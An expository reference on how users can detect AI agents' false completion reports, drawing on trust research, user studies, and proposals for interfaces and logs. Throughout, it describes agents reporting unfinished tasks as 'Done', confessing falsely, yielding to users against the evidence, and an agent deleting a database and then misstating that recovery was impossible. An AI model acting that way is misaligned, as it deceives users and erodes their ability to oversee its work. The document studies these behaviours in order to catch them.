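Not checking an agent's work can be reasonable. If an agent tidies a folder and the worst outcome is a misplaced file, a user who checks every time is wasting effort. Checking can even make things worse. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer aid, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Several of the people Dissanayake and colleagues spoke to said they checked less when the stakes were low or time was short. One participant in the experiment put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

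Knowingly skipping checks to save time can't explain all the misses in that experiment, because most people who missed a defect had checked something. People who knowingly skip a check should also be less sure of the outcome, yet participants who missed a defect stayed confident.

People sometimes skip checks even when the stakes make them worth the time. The NTSB suggests that the Royal Majesty's officers may have thought a second source unnecessary because the GPS had been so reliable. The crew had often seen it misbehave, but by the formula above, even a perfect record would not have justified skipping the check. The ship had been in service for three years, or roughly 6,600 four-hour watches. If the GPS had never failed in that time, the chance of a failure would have been about one in 6,600 per watch. With $7 million at stake, the expected loss was a little over $1,000 per watch, while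 comparing the GPS with Loran-C would have taken an officer a few minutes at most.

Danger to their own lives doesn't always make people check either. The NTSB compares the grounding with a Northwest Airlines crash at Romulus, Michigan, in August 1987. The crew had apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps and slats by hand, and they tried to take off in the wrong configuration. Accident reports leave out the many crews who did check, so we can't tell from these cases how often people skip easy checks when the stakes are high.

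Whether users notice a false report also depends on who bears the loss. If an agent falsely reports sending an invoice, the user is paid late and has good reason to look in the Sent folder. If it falsely reports telling a customer that a medicine has been recalled, most of the harm falls on the customer. The user could save a minute by not checking and might never learn of that harm.

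## Does trust adjust after a false report is found?

If an agent reports that it emailed an invoice and the user finds no invoice in the Sent folder, the user learns both that the agent failed to send the email and that its report was false. The user could go back to sending invoices by hand, keep delegating them but check the folder each time, or carry on as before. The sensible choice depends on how often the agent fails and how often it falsely reports success when it does, and a single incident is weak evidence about either.

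### Trust in the work and trust in the report

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude in which a person expects a machine or someone else to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does. The two can differ, since an operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on.

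People can trust a machine because of its performance, its process or its purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the task. Purpose is why its designers built it. In trust between people, purpose also covers motives, such as whether someone has a reason to lie.

A false report undermines a user's evidence about an agent's performance, because much of that evidence comes from the agent's own reports. Someone who has read "Done" 50 times and never checked knows only that the agent sent 50 such messages. The user may also start to doubt the agent's purpose. In Lee and See's account, machines have no intentions of their own, but people attribute intentions to sophisticated ones. Their review cites research on managers in which trust was particularly damaged when managers' actions didn't match the intentions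 they had conveyed. If the same is true of agents, users should forgive an admitted failure more readily than a hidden one.

Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how much trust differs between better and worse systems; it is poor if someone trusts a reliable agent and an unreliable one almost equally. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

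Specificity matters most for an agent that works well but reports badly. The two agents below are invented:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Failures reported as "Done" | 8 of 10 | 0 of 30 |
| "Done" messages | 98 | 70 |
| "Done" messages that are true | 91.8% | 100% |

Agent A does better work, but its reports add little information. A user who knows its record would put the chance of success at 90% before reading "Done" and at 91.8% afterwards. With Agent B, the same message would raise the user's estimate from 70% to 100%. A user with one overall level of trust in each agent would probably prefer Agent A and believe its messages. A user who judged work and reports separately would give Agent A the harder jobs and check them, but would believe Agent B about what it had finished.

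### How long caution lasts

The earlier calculation can be extended to estimate how long a user should stay cautious after catching a false report. In that example, the user's estimate of the share of false reports fell from 10% to 2% over 40 clean reports. If the user had checked all 40 and the next report was false, the estimate would rise to 2 in 51, or 3.9%, and it would take another 49 true reports to bring it back to 2%. Only reports the user has checked should count towards the 49.

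The caution Dissanayake and colleagues observed seems to have been much briefer, since their participants' success with silent defects fell from 12 of 24 right after a visible failure to one of 11 when a correct task came in between. A regular AI user the researchers had interviewed beforehand described a similar reaction to finding that an AI system had cited a nonexistent article. The discovery "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things.

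The experiment is weak evidence that caution fades, partly because the 11 cases came from six people. Also, participants resolved 14 of the 36 silent defects (38.9%) that came before the visible failure in the same round. If the failure had made them more careful and the effect had then worn off, their success rate should have fallen back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. The correct task may have reassured them, or the six people may have done badly by chance.

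The published counts are also inconsistent by one case. The overall success rate after a visible failure was 40% of 35, or 14 resolved defects, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing case belongs to the smaller group, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a probability of about 0.14 that chance alone would produce a difference this large.

Participants caught more silent defects after seeing their results halfway through, but their confidence hardly changed. On tasks with these defects, it averaged 4.17 out of five before the feedback and 4.09 after. In the second round, people who missed a defect still rated their confidence at 3.94.

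Participants changed their behaviour after the feedback, but their confidence stayed steady. They were rating their own finished solutions, not the agent. Those solutions had improved, from resolving barely a quarter of the defects to resolving half, so the same confidence was more justified. The feedback also may not have made people suspicious of the agent in particular. One participant who had failed a task without realising it said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Someone who reacts like this will check more carefully in an experiment but may not do so at work.

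### Five confidently wrong answers

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game that simulated an AI system answering 60 questions and stating its confidence in each answer. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment and then saw the truth, so they discovered every error.

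Participants could also win by betting that an answer was wrong, so their stakes measured how well they thought they could use the stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. This is close to trust in a report, but different from trust in the answers themselves.

In the control group, the system was wrong about 30% of the time but was less confident when it was wrong, and participants quickly learned to bet more. Another group saw ten questions of this sort, then five confidently wrong answers, then 45 more ordinary questions. Their bets fell and stayed low. This fits the prediction that hidden failures reduce trust more than admitted ones, although the game involved answers, not actions.

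The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single confidently wrong answer had no statistically significant effect. This matters for agents because users tend to discover false reports one at a time.

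Five such answers justified some lasting caution. Under the updating rule used above for false reports, the estimated chance of a confidently wrong answer would be 5% after the first ten questions, 24% after 15, 12% after 40 and 8.6% at the end. Participants should therefore have finished warier than before the errors, but much less wary than just after them. Their bets instead stayed flat, even though they became better at judging the answers, from 86% correct to 90%.

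This caution cost them money. Participants won their stake if they judged correctly and lost it otherwise, so someone who was right 90% of the time could expect to earn the most by always betting the full ten cents. Even the control group bet less than that. After the errors, people who had seen five confidently wrong answers earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

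Distrust also spread from one subject to another. In a further experiment, the system answered trivia and mathematics questions but was confidently wrong about only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents for that subject and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, for the other. With an agent, such a spread is justified if the model tends to report any unfinished job as done. But if the agent falsely reports sending an email because the mail tool hides its errors, the user has no new reason to doubt its reports about files.

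The game lasted less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether distrust lasts until the next day. Participants also saw the truth after every answer, whereas someone using an agent may not learn that a report was false for weeks, if ever.

### Taking part in the work

A user who has lost trust in an agent may decide to follow its work more closely. *Plan-Then-Execute* tested whether closer involvement makes trust more accurate, though not after users had discovered a failure. The 248 participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5, an old model, for six simulated errands. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and some could do neither. All participants then said whether they trusted the plan and the execution to produce a correct outcome.

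Taking part didn't make trust in the plan more appropriate. Trust was appropriate in 50% or 51% of cases in all four groups. Half of the original plans were flawed, so a person who trusted every one would have scored 50%. For the three errands that began with a flawed plan, 3% to 27% of participants judged the plan correctly, depending on the errand and group. In Lee and See's terms, resolution was very poor.

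One of these errands comes close to a false completion report. The user wanted two currency exchanges, but the plan combined them into one step and the agent made only one of the exchanges. Where participants couldn't edit the plan, the errand failed every time. Even so, 52% of those who left the execution to the agent trusted the outcome, as did 56% of those who had stepped through it action by action. They were asked about the outcome rather than a particular message, but their position was the same as that of a user who is told a half-finished task is done.

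It is also unclear who adjusts trust best. Lee and See suggest that people who are inclined to trust may adjust it better, and cite an experiment in which high scorers on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, people who were more inclined to trust were slightly worse at judging whether the execution had succeeded. Both results are correlations, and the second is weak (−0.17).

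### Learned coping or habituation?

People who have encountered an agent's failures seem less troubled by them. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who gave 187 ratings of failures they had encountered and 114 of failures they had not encountered but thought plausible. On five-point scales, those who had encountered a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points easier to notice than those who had not, and were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. These figures combine all 23 types of failure, with no separate result for misreported actions.

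The researchers favour practical coping as the explanation. People who had experienced a failure tended to propose modest remedies, such as rewriting their instructions or checking the output by hand, while people who only imagined one more often proposed restricting what the agent could do. One user, whose agent had gone beyond the requested change, threw away all of its work, redid the fix, and from then on read the diff (a line-by-line list of changes to files) before accepting any change. This person rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. The user still relied on the agent to do the work but no longer on its account of the work, which is the kind of specific trust Lee and See recommend.

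The same answers could also show habituation, in which people get used to failures without getting better at handling them. The user who redid the fix had lost work and still rated the failure near the bottom of the scale. In Dissanayake's experiment, experience with agents didn't reliably make people better at catching errors. If experience makes people more willing to delegate but no better at catching errors, they will miss more false reports.

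Mittal and colleagues suggest another mechanism, the gap between description and experience. People give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. Someone reading a 150-word scenario focuses on the failure, while someone who has lived through it also remembers many jobs that went well.

Selection may also explain part of the result. The survey recruited people who used agents very often (4.73 on a five-point scale), so anyone who had given up on agents after a bad failure was unlikely to take part. Participants could also report only failures they had noticed, which were probably easier to spot and may have done less harm. The coping explanation has the best direct support because people described specific changes in how they work, although nobody checked whether they kept to them.

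### Distrusting true reports

Trust can also fall too far. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. The equivalent for agents is a user who finds one false report and rechecks everything from then on.

Rechecking everything is sometimes justified. At the costs assumed earlier, if 5% of an agent's reports are false, a $1 check is worth making for an invoice but not for a tidied folder. A user who distrusts both kinds of report equally will waste time checking folders.

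An experiment on stated confidence shows how people come to reject good advice. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles, see advice from a simulated AI system and then give a final answer. The advice was right half of the time and came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. On some puzzles the label was well calibrated, with high confidence for correct advice and low confidence for wrong advice, while on others this pattern was reversed.

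The advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when its labels were well calibrated, but by only two when they were badly calibrated. Participants followed wrong advice more often when it was labeled high-confidence, and they often rejected correct advice labeled low-confidence. Fregosi and colleagues measured this rejection among people whose initial answer was wrong, using an index that is above 1 when more of them stay wrong than take the correct advice. The index was 5.96 for low-confidence advice and 0.53 for high-confidence advice. Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, and the two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

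A work report that always reads "Done" is like a label that always shows high confidence. Users could learn more from an agent that wrote "I think this worked, but I haven't checked" when something was more likely to be wrong. If it added the phrase to every report, they might redo work that was fine and like the agent less. Fregosi's participants rated low-confidence advice as less useful than high-confidence advice (1.87 versus 2.48 out of four). Calibration made a much smaller difference, with ratings of 2.21 when it was good and 2.09 when it was bad.

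Distrustful users can also damage good work by interfering with it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the agent had a correct plan for setting some alarms. It succeeded in 95% and 89% of cases in the two groups that could not edit the plan, compared with 75% and 82% in the two groups that could. The study invited participants in the editing groups to make changes, so they may have edited the plan without distrusting it.

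### Apologies and admissions

When a user points out a false report, the agent often apologises and promises to be more careful. None of these experiments included such an apology or promise. Dhuliawala and colleagues leave the question of how to regain trust to future work.

People respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in an older experiment that Lee and See describe, gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this effect. This is the closest evidence that words can restore reliance beyond what the record justifies. Lee and See also warn that polite software can lead people to expect more of it than it can deliver. An apology might have a similar effect to gossip, though it comes from the system that made the error rather than from other people.

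Apologies may do little, partly because many users find them excessive. Mittal's survey lists disproportionate flattery or apology as a failure, and 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. One Reddit user complained that an agent had apologised 64 times while stuck in a loop.

An agent's admission of failure deserves more trust if it comes before the user has checked. If an agent writes "I couldn't send the invoice" at that point, the user learns that the agent reports at least some of its failures. An admission after a challenge is much weaker evidence. Agent A in the table above could apologise every time a user caught it and still report eight out of ten failures as "Done". After the Replit agent admitted deleting Jason Lemkin's database, it wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

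An admission can also be false. In the same survey, 15 of 17 people had seen an agent give in to a user despite the evidence. Such an agent might respond to "You never sent it, did you?" by confessing to a failure that didn't happen. A user who believes the confession and resends the invoice may bill Dana twice.

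## Which interface designs help users catch false reports?

If users can't tell from an agent's report or confession whether the invoice went out, they need to see evidence that depends on what actually happened. Researchers have proposed many interfaces that could show such evidence but have tested few of them on people. In the two closest tests, new designs made users more confident but did not clearly make them better at spotting errors.

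### What products show when an agent finishes

Users have trouble understanding the outcome of a task even when the agent says nothing false. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that some users of commercial agents couldn't tell whether a task was complete or where to find the output. Others knew that something had gone wrong but not what, and some complained of too much text. Adding explanations to solve the first two problems will make the excess text worse.

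Products typically end a task with a summary written by the model and some supporting material. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini adds links to the web pages it used, in the text or in a side panel, while OpenAI's Operator has included screenshots. Mittal and colleagues note that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot displays its actions, tool use and the files it changed. Neither paper describes a product whose closing message separates results the software has confirmed from actions the agent only attempted.

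A link opens the page in its default state, without the filters or search terms the agent used, so the user has to recreate them. A full trace keeps those details but mixes them with many irrelevant steps. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 96 web agent runs by hand and found that the average run had 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were needed to check the answer. The rest were mostly failed attempts, abandoned searches and loading pages.

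### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

After their first study of Magentic-UI, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of an agent's trace and tested them with twelve employees of a large technology firm, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. Participants imagined returning to a task the agent had finished and judged whether its answer was correct. The tasks were questions whose answers generally took more than one screenshot to check.

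The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The citation design was a short text about the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The checklist, which the researchers call a specification, listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. In a task about the price of a museum membership, for example, the agent assumed that the family would bring no guests. Users could still open the full trace in all three designs.

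Each participant used every design on three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages:

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 7 min 7 s |
| Citations | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 4 min 54 s |
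| Checklist | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 9 min 2 s |

The checklist did best, but this is weak evidence that it is the best design. Each design had its own tasks, so the checklist's errors may have been easier to catch, and it beat the flowchart by only six answers. Participants could also choose "insufficient information", which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks. No group used the trace alone, so the study can't show whether any of the summaries improved on it.

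The checklist also took nine minutes, which is long for checking most everyday jobs, although thinking aloud added to the time. With the costs assumed earlier ($1 a minute and a $50 loss from an unsent invoice), a nine-minute check that exposes 65% of errors saves money only if more than about 28% of reports are false.

### Why a reasonable process is poor evidence

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Another thought it was logical for the agent to visit a website and look through its directory of people.

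Users catch some errors by comparing the agent's steps with how they would do the task themselves. One participant correctly rejected an answer because the flowchart had no step for checking whether a reviewer had a child, which the question required. But if the agent describes a step and performs it badly, or not at all, the description looks the same as it would for a successful run.

False completion reports are therefore especially hard to catch this way. If an agent falsely claims to have emailed an invoice, a flowchart drawn from its description would include that step, just as the user expects. The user can confirm that sending the email made sense, but not that the agent sent it. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took a similar shortcut when they treated an agreed plan as a guide to what the agent had done.

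Hiding the process isn't a good solution either. Participants complained that the checklist took information out of context. They went back to the original trace eight times when using the checklist, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. The eight participants who ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full trace first on average, although the twelve who ranked them by preference put it last.

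### The checklist against the standard trace

For a third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the trace and compared it with the standard display. Clicking a requirement highlighted the matching text and screenshot. A green check mark meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant the result was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it.

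Twelve new participants from a large technology firm judged eight answers, four with each display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use a web browser freely and had about five minutes per task. The study balanced the order of the displays and tasks across participants, which makes the comparison fairer than the previous one.

Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the standard trace and 77.1% with the checklist. A calculation from the published results shows that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with both. Twelve people judged two right and two wrong answers per display, or 24 of each kind, so the percentages correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgments out of 48. With the checklist, nobody rejected a right answer, which leaves 37 − 24 = 13 wrong answers caught. With the standard trace, participants rejected two right answers, leaving 35 − 22 = 13.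 (The paper doesn't print the number of rejections, but two is the number that reproduces its overall averages for time and confidence.)

| | Standard trace | Linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
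| Confidence when catching an error (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People who found an error found it about 40 seconds sooner with the checklist, but the difference across all answers was only 12 seconds. With so few participants, even the larger difference could be due to chance. The study also can't rule out a moderate effect on accuracy in either direction.

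The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the standard trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one (3.64 against 5.05), so someone who rechecked whenever they felt unsure would have rechecked many of the wrong answers. With the checklist, people were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones.

The check marks may be part of the cause. The researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's trace. If the agent wrongly stated in the trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green mark. A checklist made this way would have marked all three items in the first study's pizza order as added.

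This is a serious flaw in a tool for catching false reports, because it makes one false sentence look like two pieces of evidence. The flaw is also realistic, since software that read only the agent's account would make the same mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that wrongly confirmed requirements might have contributed to the rise in confidence. One participant was uneasy that a check mark made the system look completely certain.

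The result therefore applies to checklists that repeat the agent's account. A checklist filled in from the cart or the mailbox might do much better, but the study didn't test one.

### What other displays would reveal

Suppose an agent reports that it emailed an invoice but never called the mail tool. The second column of this table is an inference about what each design would show in that case.

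| Design | What the user would see | Tests on users |
|---|---|---|
| Preview before sending | A correct draft | Users wanted it; no catch rate |
| Before-and-after difference | No new message in the Sent folder | None for false reports |
| Screenshots or a recording | No picture of a sent message | Only combined with other features |
| Live page | A Sent folder without the email | One, with search tasks |
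| List of what was not done | "Email not sent", if software compiles the list from records | Only as part of the checklist |
| Marks for attempted, confirmed and unknown | "No attempt recorded" | None for marks based on the end state |
| Uncertainty cue | Whatever the model writes | Effects on reliance, not on catching false reports |
| Prompt to judge first | Nothing new, but a reason to look | One on AI-written plans |

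Zhang and colleagues' HANSEL is the best-tested system for showing the user a real page. It picks out the pages an agent relied on, reopens them with the same filters and search terms, and highlights the relevant passages. The user can click through each page. If the agent searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can correct the location on the page.

Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and a more ordinary display, with an answer and source links, for another four. Both displays included the full trace. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 67.9% of cases with HANSEL and 60.7% with the ordinary display, which works out at 19 and 17 of 28. The difference in accuracy across all tasks was not statistically significant. With HANSEL, participants who reached a correct answer took 130 seconds on average, compared with 168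 with the ordinary display, and average confidence across all tasks was 6.05 out of seven, compared with 4.82.

As with the checklist, confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy. Some participants used the pages to investigate, while others only checked that the agent had taken the expected steps. This suggests real evidence doesn't help much if people use it only to confirm that the process was reasonable. A researcher was present throughout and had asked for correct answers, so participants probably checked more than they would at home.

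HANSEL was built for finding information, and its method would have to be adapted for tasks that change something. It restores a page by repeating the agent's clicks, which is harmless when the agent applied a filter but could buy an item twice when the agent made a purchase. To show whether an invoice was sent, the interface should open the current Sent folder without clicking "send" again.

A diff lists what changed in a file, folder or mailbox. Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together. If a program generates the diff by comparing the actual files, the agent's description can't influence it. In the Reddit case where the agent reported updating 15 files, the diff would have listed 14. The user would still have had to notice that one was missing. A diff also can't show whether the agent took an action that changes nothing,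 such as reading a contract.

Making an agent's work easier to inspect may help users find slightly more problems. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) compared an ordinary agent with Pista, which explains its work in place and lets users explore alternatives. Sixteen people found an average of 2.12 issues per session with Pista and 1.75 with the ordinary agent. The rates of successful solutions were nearly equal (53% and 50%). Because the issues were faults in spreadsheets rather than false claims about actions, the study is only indirect evidence that such a design helps users catch false reports.

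Screenshots and recordings are harder for the model to get wrong if the software captures them. Mittal and colleagues recommend short video replays as evidence after a run, but have not tested them. But Magentic-UI sometimes took screenshots before a page had loaded, and the researchers had to replace them by hand for their study of the three designs. Some participants also didn't open every screenshot when a claim had several. A missing action is even harder to spot in a series of screenshots, because the user has to notice that none of them shows it.

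### Showing what the agent did not do

A list of what the agent did not do addresses this problem directly. One participant in the study of the three designs preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find. The other displays conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that traces should also include dead ends and sources the agent did not investigate.

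Zhang and colleagues point out that an empty list of evidence pages can also be informative. One agent, asked which wheelchair-accessible bar was closest to a museum in Philadelphia, answered from "domain knowledge" without consulting a page. HANSEL would show no evidence pages for this answer, which should make a user suspicious even if the answer sounds right. Their user study didn't include this case.

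For some tasks, software could easily compile such a list. An interface could count the files an agent opened, as OverclaimBench did, and display "opened 40 of 200 files" above the agent's review. The user would not have to suspect anything or know where to look. The count wouldn't show whether the agent had read the 40 files carefully, but it would contradict a claim to have read all 200.

Missing work is harder to list when the task has no clear limit. A program can count the files in a folder, but not all the websites an agent might have consulted. Several participants in the third study wondered whether the agent had overlooked better sources, and one said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

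### Attempted, confirmed and unknown

The word "Done" can mean that the agent asked for something to happen, that a service accepted the request, or that the result now exists, and agents can confuse these meanings. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), agents that decided for themselves when a job was complete reported completion falsely in 21 of 56 trials without a deliberate fault. In five of the 21, the agent assumed that data had arrived because the transfer had been submitted successfully, while the destination still held zero bytes. When completion instead depended on the state of the destination at the time of the report, one of 56 trials ended in a false completion.

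Those trials tested agents, not readers, but they show why an interface should mark "attempted" and "confirmed" actions differently. "Attempted" should mean the record contains a tool call, and "confirmed" should mean the software has checked the result afterwards. "Unknown" is for anything the software can't check, such as whether Dana has read the email.

Whether the model or the surrounding software sets the marks matters as much as their wording. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) concludes that progress reports written by a model are useful for diagnosis but unsafe as the only authority when the software can supply the same information. If the model can write "confirmed" next to its own claims, the marks have the same flaw as the green check marks in the third study.

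An interface also needs to distinguish actions that failed from actions whose outcome is unknown. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that looks up the source cited for each claim and accepts or rejects the claim. In one example, it rejects a claim that an agent emailed a report because it can't retrieve the cited source. That is a sensible reason not to trust the claim, but it doesn't prove that the email wasn't sent. A user who takes "rejected" to mean "not sent" might send the report again.

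### Approval comes too early

In many designs, the user checks an action before it happens. Almost all participants in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) were dissatisfied when an agent sent an email without showing it to them first, though some wanted no interruptions while the agent searched for files. The paper recommends a draft preview for outgoing messages and a before-and-after view for file changes. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a similar interface that shows the proposed command, affected files and planned changes, and sends an email only after the user confirms.

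A preview is a good way for the user to catch the wrong invoice before the agent emails it. It can't show that the email went out, because the user sees it before the agent acts. After the user presses "send", the mail service may reject the attachment, or the agent may never send the email. In either case, the record shows that the user gave permission, and the draft looks the same as it would if the email had been sent.

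Approval may make the false report more convincing. A user who has read and approved a draft email is likely to remember it as sent, although none of these studies tested this. An ordinary mail program partly avoids the problem by displaying an error or moving the message to the Sent folder. An agent's interface similarly needs to show the actual result after approval, in the same place where the user saw the draft.

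An interface should clearly label whether it is showing an agent's proposed file edits or a comparison of the files before and after. The two can look identical on screen, but only the comparison shows what the agent changed.

### Telling users that the agent is unsure

In *Keeping Agents Honest*, presented at the 2026 Americas Conference on Information Systems, Asisof, Sou and Nißen argue that cues that an AI system may be wrong, such as "I'm not sure", motivate people to verify its answer. They ran an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. People who verified an answer through the agent's own explanation reported less trust and reliance than those who checked its sources, but found the process smoother. Many users may therefore choose to check a false work report by asking the agent that wrote it.

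Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, compared the effects of showing people two sources of uncertainty in an AI prediction, randomness in the data and gaps in the system's knowledge. Showing either made people rely on the predictions less, and showing randomness had the larger effect. This doesn't show that such cues help people catch false reports, because lower reliance helps only if people come to doubt wrong outputs more than right ones. Fregosi's experiment with logic puzzles showed that badly calibrated cues lead people to reject good advice.

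Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, found that the level of detail at which an interface shows uncertainty changes how people verify a model's output, and can shift them towards relying on the model and its cues. A user might check only the sentences marked as doubtful. This would be efficient if the marks were accurate, but the user would miss a fabricated action stated with full confidence.

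Checking can resolve most uncertainty about a completed action, unlike the uncertainty in these experiments. If the agent writes "I think the email was sent", the software should check the Sent folder instead of passing the doubt on to the user. Uncertainty cues are more useful for questions that no available record can settle, such as whether the message ended up in the recipient's spam folder.

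### Making users think first

Designers sometimes add a step that forces people to think before they can continue, called a cognitive forcing function. The user might have to write down an answer before seeing the machine's, or explain why the machine could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. People tended to find the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome.

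In one experiment, 214 people reviewed five AI-written plans and the drafts based on them. Three plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no prompt.

The group prompted to consider assumptions accepted flawed work least often. Its rate was significantly lower than that of the group prompted to imagine a changed step, but not significantly lower than that of the group with no prompt. The assumptions group finished with 45 people and the no-prompt group with 60, so uneven dropout may have affected the comparison.

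A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to show the opposite. In it, the assumptions group had less than half the unprompted group's odds of accurate feedback. However, the adjusted ranking of the four groups is the exact reverse of the unadjusted one, and the comparison between flawed and flawless tasks is also reversed. The most likely explanation is that this analysis counted mistakes instead of correct judgments. The prompt helped considerably if that is right and did harm if it isn't, but the paper doesn't resolve the contradiction.

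The benefit of such prompts is uncertain in other research too. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models, cites work in which forcing functions may have worsened automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless include them in a list of proposals, along with planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether its overseer is still paying attention.

A prompt also has to suit what the user is judging. People can form their own view of a logic puzzle or a plan, but someone who was away while the agent worked can only guess whether it sent an email. Asking "Where would you see the result if it had worked?" is more useful than asking "Do you think this worked?" because the answer gives the user a place to look. If the interface can already identify that place, it could open it for the user.

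### Rewriting one "Done" message

Suppose the agent emails the March invoice to Dana but can't save the copy, because the Harlow folder is read-only. It reports, "Done! I've emailed the March invoice to Dana and saved a copy in the Harlow folder." A better message would begin with the user's original request and the line "One of two parts complete: no copy in the Harlow folder." Below that, it would show:

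| Part of the request | Status | What the software found at 10:43 |
|---|---|---|
| Save a copy in the Harlow folder | Attempted, failed | Error: folder is read-only. No March invoice in the folder. [Open folder] |
| Email the March invoice to Dana | Confirmed sent | One new message to Dana in the Sent folder, with "Invoice-March.pdf" attached. [Open message] |
| Delivery to Dana | Unknown | No bounce so far |

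The failed part comes first because a reader who skims the message may stop after one line. The software fills in the last two columns from the execution log, the folder and the mailbox. The agent can add a comment underneath, clearly labeled as its own, to explain the failure or suggest another folder.

The same layout would expose most of the false reports in the invoice example from the start of this reference. If the agent had never called the mail tool, the status would be "No attempt recorded". If a second agent had replied "filed" without filing anything, the folder would still be empty. If the agent had attached February's invoice, "Confirmed sent" would be true but the file name would be wrong, so the user would have to read the line or open the attachment to notice the mistake.

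Something also has to divide the request into parts. If a model does this, it may leave out a part, such as the copy, and the message would then show one part out of one complete. Displaying the original request gives the user a chance to notice the omission. For a request such as "compare the invoice with the contract before sending", the software could confirm only that the agent opened both files, so it would have to leave the comparison marked "unknown".

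When everything has worked, the message can be much shorter, such as "Invoice in Sent, copy in the Harlow folder", with a link to each. A full table after every small task would add to the text users already complain about, and they would soon stop reading it.

Nobody has tested this message on users. The results for the checklist and HANSEL suggest that it would make people more confident, whether or not they caught more errors. That would help if "confirmed" always meant that the software had found the email in the Sent folder. If the software only repeated the agent's claim, the table would probably mislead people more than the original sentence did.

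## Which logs and records expose an action that never happened?

An interface can mark an email as "confirmed" only if it has a record to go by, and the value of that record depends on who wrote it. For the email to Dana, there are four possible records:

| Record | Who writes it | What it can expose | What it can leave hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work report | The model | Claims that clash with each other or with something the user knows | Invented calls, failed calls, wrong files |
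| Execution log | The harness | Invented calls, failed calls and, if it includes the arguments, actions on the wrong object | A successful call that had no lasting effect; anything the harness didn't record |
| Receipt | The outside service, such as the mail provider | Calls that the service refused | Steps that involved no outside service; invented calls, if the service doesn't always issue receipts |
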